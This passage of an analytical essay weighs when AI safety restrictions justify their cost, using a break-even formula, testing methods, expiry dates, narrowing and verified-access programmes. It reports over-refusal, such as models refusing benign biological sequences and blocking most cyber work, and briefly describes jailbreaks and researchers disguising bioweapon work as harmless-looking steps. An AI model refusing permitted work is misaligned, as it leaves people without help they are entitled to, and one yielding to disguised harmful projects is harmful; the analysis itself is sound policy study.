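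This sample includes people who never complained and people who left, and it must also include fallbacks and partial answers. When reviewers compare two versions, they should not know which version produced each refusal.

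## How to decide whether a restriction still earns its cost

A restriction earns its cost if the harm it prevents outweighs the help it blocks. Only its marginal effect counts, because a restriction prevents nothing if the others would have stopped the same requests anyway. By this standard, a developer should keep a restriction if:

π × ΔTPR × H > (1 − π) × ΔFPR × C

- π is the share of all requests that are harmful.
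- ΔTPR is the share of harmful requests that only this restriction blocks.
- ΔFPR is the share of harmless requests that only this restriction blocks.
- H is the average harm prevented by blocking one harmful request.
- C is the average cost of one needless block.

The left side is the harm that the restriction prevents per request, and the right side is what it costs per request.

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that the restriction alone blocks 1% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. In 100 million requests, the numbers are:

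| | Requests | Blocked only by this restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | 499,995 |

The restriction needlessly blocks about 50,000 people for each harmful request it stops. If each needless block wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the restriction is worth keeping only if stopping an average harmful request is worth more than $50,000.

Rearranging the formula gives this break-even point for any inputs:

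H / C > ((1 − π) / π) × (ΔFPR / ΔTPR)

| Change to the example | Needless blocks that one prevented harm must outweigh |
|---|---|
| None | 50,000 |
| One request in 1,000 is harmful | 500 |
| One request in a million is harmful | 500,000 |
| The restriction alone blocks 10% of harmful requests | 5,000 |
| The restriction alone blocks 0.05% of harmless requests | 5,000 |
| The restriction alone blocks no harmful requests | No number is enough |

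The last row describes Opus 4.7's extra refusals on the protein design test, unless they also stop disguised requests, which the test left out.

All the rates must be for the same set of requests. Suppose the restriction in the example affects only biology, which makes up 1% of requests and includes all the harmful ones. Within biology, one request in 1,000 is harmful and the restriction blocks half of the harmless ones, so the break-even point is still about 50,000. A developer that combines the harmful share for biology with the 0.5% false positive rate for all requests will get 500 instead, which makes the restriction look a hundred times easier to justify.

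*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a test in which a first AI checker caught 88.0% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless ones. Adding a second checker, which examined the requests the first had passed, raised these rates to 92.3% and 4.3%, so ΔTPR was 4.3 percentage points and ΔFPR was 1.7. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, the second checker would be worth keeping only if each harm it prevented outweighed about 40,000 needless blocks. But the percentages are consistent with a test of only 117 requests of each kind, in which case the second checker caught five more harmful requests and wrongly stopped two more harmless ones. A difference of one request would noticeably change the result.

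### Estimating the terms

The most direct way to measure ΔTPR and ΔFPR is to run the same harmful and harmless prompts with every restriction on, then again with one switched off. This is easy for a system prompt or a classifier. Testing a restriction added through refusal training requires retraining the model without it, so the developer will probably run such tests less often and on smaller models.

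The developer can also replay past requests. If a classifier's result is recorded for each one, engineers can identify the requests that only it would have blocked, without exposing anyone to a less restricted model. A replay can't show what people would have asked next if the classifier had let them continue. It also requires saved conversations, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 30 days as the default retention period for Mythos models, so a replay might cover only the past month and miss rare kinds of misuse.

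Reviewing a random sample of blocked requests is a good way to measure false positives but a poor way to detect rare harms. In the worked example, only one in 50,000 of the requests that the restriction alone blocks is harmful, so a sample of 400 would have less than a 1% chance of including one. Reviewers would almost certainly find only false positives and might conclude that the restriction does no good, even though it stops ten harmful requests in every 100 million.

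To estimate ΔTPR, a developer needs a separate collection of harmful requests, including real ones from past investigations and disguised ones written by testers. Estimating π is harder because investigators find only some of the misuse, so the number of confirmed cases gives only a lower limit. If reviewers can find most of the harmful requests that only this restriction blocks, they can count those requests instead of estimating π and ΔTPR separately, because the formula uses only the product of the two.

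In a limited trial, the developer removes the restriction for a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares them with everyone else. At the rates in the example, a trial covering a million requests would let through about 5,000 harmless requests that the restriction would have blocked, enough to see whether people finished their work faster or came back more often. It would let through only 0.1 additional harmful requests on average. The trial can therefore measure the benefit of removal but provides almost no evidence about the danger. A developer should also not run a trial if a single success for an attacker would be unacceptable.

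C depends on what happens after a block. Anthropic's paired models, Fable and Mythos, give a rough measure of C because they differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. It reported 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a related science test, and attributed the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. These gaps measure the combined effect of several safeguards on scores, after any help from the fallback model. They don't include the time a person spends working out why an answer changed.

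H is the hardest term to estimate. It helps to split it into the chance that the person would try to cause harm, how much the answer would improve their chance of success, and the damage they would do. Suppose one in 100 people who make a certain harmful request would go through with a fraud, the model's answer would raise their chance of success by five percentage points, and a successful fraud costs its victims $2 million. H is then:

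0.01 × 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $1,000

At a break-even point of 50,000, the restriction would be worth keeping only if a needless block cost less than two cents. The inputs are guesses, but the developer only has to judge whether H is likely to be above or below the break-even point, and in many cases the two will be far enough apart to tell.

### Testing restrictions in groups

If a developer tested the three identical rules from the earlier arithmetic by removing one at a time, no test would show a loss of protection, because the other two rules would still be in place. Removing all three at once would then lose that protection. The developer should remove one rule and repeat the tests before judging the next.

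A developer should also test removing all the restrictions on a subject together. Testing every combination of 30 restrictions is impractical because there are more than a billion, but five restrictions on the same subject have only 32. Classifiers may not need separate tests. If the developer logs each classifier's decision on every request, including requests that another classifier has already blocked, it can use that log to work out what any combination would have stopped.

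The log has to match how the system makes decisions. *Unimodal Shortcuts* distinguishes two ways to combine a pair of checkers. In screening, the second checker examines what the first has passed, and either can block a request. In confirmation, the second examines what the first has flagged, and the system blocks a request only if both flag it. Screening blocks more requests, both harmful and harmless, while confirmation reduces false positives but can also let harmful requests through. The study criticises an earlier implementation that took its costs from one arrangement and its blocking decisions from the other. That implementation also calculated part of its catch rate without using the second checker's results, and the figure could be negative. Separate scores for two checkers can't show how well they work together, because that depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

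Refusal training may affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects, so any test of it has to include harmless requests about subjects that the removed examples did not cover.

### When the same help becomes available elsewhere

A restriction prevents less harm once people can easily get the same help elsewhere. The harm prevented (H) therefore falls over time for many restrictions, even if the model and the restriction stay the same.

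Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, published in July 2026, takes this into account. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
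- Breadth is how many kinds of attack or target it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbroken model that found it then, before other tools could, would have provided a large capability gain. The same discovery today would provide no gain because every scanner already detects the flaw.

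The same reasoning applies to restrictions. A rule against helping people find Log4Shell would have been valuable in 2021, but today it would mostly hinder people checking whether their own systems are still vulnerable. The classifier Anthropic added in July 2026 after the Amazon report is a more recent example. Other models could find the same flaws, so the jailbreak would probably have received a low score for capability gain.

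Help that is available elsewhere can still be valuable to attackers. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the draft also treats a technique as severe if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. A model can do that by gathering scattered public information into a clear plan. To judge whether a restriction still matters, testers could ask people to complete a harmful task in a safe setting, some with the restricted model plus public sources and others with the unrestricted one.

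Under the draft, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Staff can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. This protects against pressure to play down a serious jailbreak, but it also prevents staff from correcting the formula when it overstates a risk. If the company used these levels to decide which restrictions to add, it would add some unnecessary ones in those cases. The Log4Shell example shows that a fresh assessment can still produce a lower score, but somebody has to carry one out.

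Anthropic could use its own forecasts to decide when to review a restriction. In June 2026, it expected other models to reach Mythos-level cybersecurity skills within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. A restriction justified by skills that only Mythos had would be due for review between December 2026 and June 2027.

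The calculation can also give the date when a restriction stops being worthwhile. Suppose preventing one harm is worth 200,000 needless blocks when the restriction starts, and that figure halves every six months as other tools catch up. If the break-even point is 50,000, the restriction reaches it after a year.

Comparing a model with its competitors also has two weaknesses. If every developer drops a restriction as soon as one rival does, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. Harmful help is also less accessible when it comes only from one obscure model than when it comes from a product that hundreds of millions of people use. H can rise as well as fall, because a rule that hardly mattered for a weak model may become important when its successor can carry out the whole task.

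### Owners, reasons and expiry dates

Someone still has to do these calculations, and staff who fear blame or don't think of removing rules are unlikely to start on their own. A developer can make a review more likely by recording four things when it adds a restriction: who is responsible for it, why it exists, when somebody will review it and when it expires. This invented record is for a restriction added after a teenager was hurt making a dangerous gas:

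| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the chemical safety team |
| Reason | The model explained how to make a toxic gas from household products |
| Intended effect | Block instructions for making the gas but allow warnings about which products to keep apart |
| Measured effect at launch | Alone blocks 40 of 200 harmful test requests and 0.02% of harmless ones |
| Scheduled review | After six months, or when a new model is ready for testing |
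| Expiry date | After 12 months, unless the owner shows that it still blocks harmful requests that nothing else would |

The restriction's owner is responsible for deciding whether to keep it as well as for maintaining it. If nobody has the authority to remove it, each employee can safely leave the decision to someone else. The owner also needs protection from blame when a careful decision turns out badly, and only senior management can provide it.

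Reviewers can test a restriction more easily if its stated reason is specific. "Prevent chemical harm" would justify the restriction forever, but if the reason names a particular kind of help, reviewers can check whether the model still gives it and whether other safeguards would catch it. They can also check whether the facts behind a rule have changed. If the 1929 cutoff in the Fable 5.1 prompt followed US copyright law, for example, any reviewer who read a note saying so would have known to update it each January.

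An employee who wants to remove a restriction with no expiry date must prove that removal is safe. Adding an expiry date shifts the burden to the restriction's owner, who must show that it is still useful. This is reasonable for low-risk rules, but it would be reckless to let a biological weapons filter switch off because its owner was away. When a restriction like that reaches its expiry date, someone senior should have to decide whether to keep it, and it should stay in force until they do.

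An early review should also follow events such as a new base model, a better fallback, a change in the law, a surge in complaints or a change in what people ask. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested an automatic alarm for the last of these with four safety classifiers. It detected 91.5% of the changes and gave false alarms in 5.6% of 800 comparison runs. Such an alarm doesn't measure whether a restriction is still worthwhile, but it can show the owner that the last test no longer reflects how people use the model.

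### What happened when governments tried this

Governments have used expiry dates, known as sunset clauses, for decades. In 1976 Colorado became the first US state to pass a general sunset law, under which certain public agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. About three dozen states had passed similar laws by the early 1980s. Several later suspended or repealed them, partly because the reviews didn't seem worth the time they took. Texas still reviews each agency, usually every 12 years. Its legislature has abolished or merged dozens of agencies but renewed most of those reviewed, often with changes.

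Renewal can become routine even for contested powers. The Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The expiry dates forced Congress to debate these powers, but after a short extension it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020.

A sunset clause can also end a rule even if people haven't agreed that the rule has stopped working. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, although many people still thought it prevented deaths. An AI developer could lose a useful restriction in the same way if its staff disagreed or were too busy to complete the review.

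Scheduled reviews of rules with no expiry date have been weaker. Since 1980, US law has required agencies to review rules with a large effect on small businesses within ten years. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that such mandatory reviews most often led to no change. Voluntary reviews led to action more often, but agencies probably chose rules they already suspected of causing problems, so the difference doesn't prove that voluntary reviews are better.

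This and the limited success of the presidential reviews that Mandel and Carew describe suggest that scheduling a review does little by itself. The reviewer needs data, time and some independence from the people who wrote the rule. A developer could give each review to a team that did not create the restriction, and start with the restrictions that block the largest number of harmless requests. It could also measure how much permitted help each removal restores, because counting removals, as the 2025 ten-for-one order does, would encourage it to delete rules that no longer have any effect.

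AI developers have one advantage over legislatures: they can replay a million requests with and without a classifier and compare the results, whereas a government usually can't test a law this way.

### Narrowing, fallback and verified access

A restriction that fails the test does not have to disappear entirely. Three other options change different parts of the formula:

| Option | Effect | Main drawback |
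|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ends both the protection and the needless blocks | Harmful requests that only this restriction stopped now get through |
| Narrowing | Lowers ΔFPR, ideally without lowering ΔTPR | Takes new rules, data and tests |
| Fallback | Lowers C | Users get a weaker answer, and attackers may get some help too |
| Verified access | Lowers ΔFPR for approved users | Some legitimate users can't qualify or don't apply |

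Narrowing is usually the best choice when a restriction stops serious harm but covers too much, as Anthropic's biology filter did before August 2026. A developer can also narrow a restriction without changing the original rule, by checking blocked cases again. *SIRF* (2026) describes such a system for controlling risky activity on an online service. A simple model flags suspicious cases, and a second model releases only those it rates most likely to be harmless. This released about 20% of the legitimate cases that the first model had wrongly flagged. Unclear cases stayed restricted, so most mistakes remained, but the operator could keep its original filter.

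Accepting slightly lower detection can sometimes avoid many false positives. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave Claude models biological sequences to screen for danger and recorded how often they refused. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of benign ones, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of toxins and 6.6% of benign sequences. If a developer could move a restriction from Sonnet 5's refusal rates to Opus 4.8's, it would lose 6.4 percentage points of detection and avoid 31 points of needless refusals. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, keeping the stricter restriction would make sense only if preventing one harm outweighed about 480,000 needless refusals. The difference between the two models on toxins could also be due to chance. Screening a toxin is itself a safety task, so refusing to do it doesn't necessarily prevent any harm, and these figures are more useful as an illustration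 of the trade-off than as a measure of protection.

A fallback helps most when the weaker model can handle the harmless request but can't give dangerous help. If the two models are equally good at a subject, the fallback adds no protection. If the weaker one is much worse, users lose nearly as much as they would from a refusal. The developer therefore has to reassess the fallback whenever it upgrades either model.

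Verified access uses information about the person making the request. A request to write an exploit may look the same whether it comes from a criminal or a bank's security team, so no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) acknowledges that its generally available models "block most cyber work". The programme gives approved professionals the same models with fewer blocks, plus access to Mythos.

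Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, describes three levels:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, but longer at present |
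| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None |

Applicants must prove their identity, and those who want the higher levels need evidence such as professional certificates or a record of finding flaws. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access. Some uses, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

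The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists, whose research requests Fable still sends to a weaker model. It gives them access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and keeps the restrictions on other subjects. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the program had enrolled only its first participants, in partnership with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI runs a similar program for selected institutions with which it has service agreements. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

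These programmes reduce over-refusal for the people they admit, but they also have drawbacks. If an application takes two hours and a needless block wastes five minutes, applying saves time only after 24 blocks. A student with one question about toxicology won't bother. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access, however skilled, because only organisations qualify. A small testing firm without other credentials must have been registered for at least a year. Most users also have to let Anthropic keep their data for monitoring.

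Verified access could also make the general restriction last longer. The professionals who can best explain what is wrong with a filter get an exemption and stop complaining. The users still subject to the filter include a larger share of attackers and people with only occasional needs, so the filter may look better justified. Developers should therefore keep measuring how the restriction affects people without verified access.

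### Objections to removing restrictions

The most serious objection is that rare catastrophes dominate the calculation. Suppose one in ten million of the harmful requests that a restriction blocks would have led to a disaster costing $1 trillion. That adds $100,000 to H, twice the amount needed to justify the restriction in the first example if a needless block costs a dollar. If the chance is one in 100 million, it adds only $10,000, and the restriction is not justified. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart, so the decision seems to rest on a guess.

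This is a good reason for caution in subjects such as biology. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find anywhere else, which is evidence that a request could lead to a disaster. But the argument doesn't justify every restriction on a dangerous subject. If a restriction blocks no harmful requests that the others would let through, ΔTPR is zero, and the restriction has no expected benefit however large the disaster would be. Developers can measure ΔTPR far more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They should also look for evidence that the model gives attackers useful help, because otherwise an imagined disaster with a tiny probability could justify blocking almost any subject.

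However, measuring requests one at a time can understate what a restriction prevents. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) describes researchers who hid the purpose of their work from Claude's safeguards. In biology, each request can look legitimate even when the whole project is dangerous. Blocking one harmless-looking step might stop such a project, but a reviewer who saw only that step would record a false positive. Tests of biology restrictions therefore need to include whole projects split into harmless-looking steps.

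Another objection is that a rule that rarely blocks anything harmful may still be useful, because attackers know about it and don't try. We can't tell from past requests what people would ask if the rule were removed.

When a rule stops few harmful requests, the case for removing it depends on how many harmless ones it blocks. If it rarely blocks those either, it barely affects users, and the developer gains little by removing it. The decision is harder when the rule blocks many harmless requests, because it may stop few harmful ones only because it deters people from trying. To look for signs of deterrence, the developer can check whether people make such requests to models without the rule, whether they try reworded versions just outside its boundary, and whether attackers discuss it online. If the danger is small enough, the developer can also lift the rule for some users without announcing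 it and watch for new attempts. Deterrence is unlikely if users can't detect the rule, since attackers can't avoid a restriction they don't know exists.

Announcing that a restriction has been removed can also help attackers. If a company says it no longer blocks questions about a certain technique, people who had given up may try again, and they may learn which weaknesses the company was worried about. But attackers can already test a visible safeguard to find what it blocks, while most ordinary users won't repeat a request that the model once refused. Keeping a removal secret could therefore deprive legitimate users of its benefits for longer than it delays attackers.

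A developer can publish the general subject and the measured effect without giving examples of what the old restriction caught. For the most dangerous subjects, it could show the details to an independent reviewer and publish only the reviewer's conclusion. It should also monitor the subject more closely for a few weeks after removing a restriction and keep the old classifier ready to switch back on.

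### Restrictions that need stronger evidence before removal

The formula doesn't account for the fact that removing a restriction is often harder to undo than keeping one. Keeping a useless restriction for another month means users lose another month of help, but if the developer removes a useful one, an attacker may learn something that the developer can't take back.

Removing a restriction should require stronger justification when a mistake could kill many people or cause irreparable damage. The clearest case is restrictions on help with biological and chemical weapons, followed by those on help with attacking power grids and similar systems. The justification should be stronger still if the model offers help that is unavailable elsewhere, or if the developer would probably not notice misuse until it was too late. Rules that protect children also deserve extra care, because children who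 are harmed may be unable to complain, while needless blocks mostly affect other people, who can.

It also matters whether a developer can restore the restriction if removing it turns out to be a mistake. It can restore a classifier or a line in a system prompt within hours, but it can't restore refusal training in a model whose weights it has released for anyone to download.

A higher bar could mean that the developer removes a restriction only if the estimated harm from keeping it is more than ten times the benefit, a second team repeats the tests, and the tests include removing the whole group of related restrictions. The developer should still review the restriction, because restrictions with the most serious purposes can also block the most valuable work. Narrowing the restriction or giving verified users access may restore much of that work while keeping the protection.

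The opposite approach makes sense for rules about style, outdated facts or information found in any library. The developer can remove such a rule on modest evidence and put it back if problems appear, as Anthropic did with its list of banned words.
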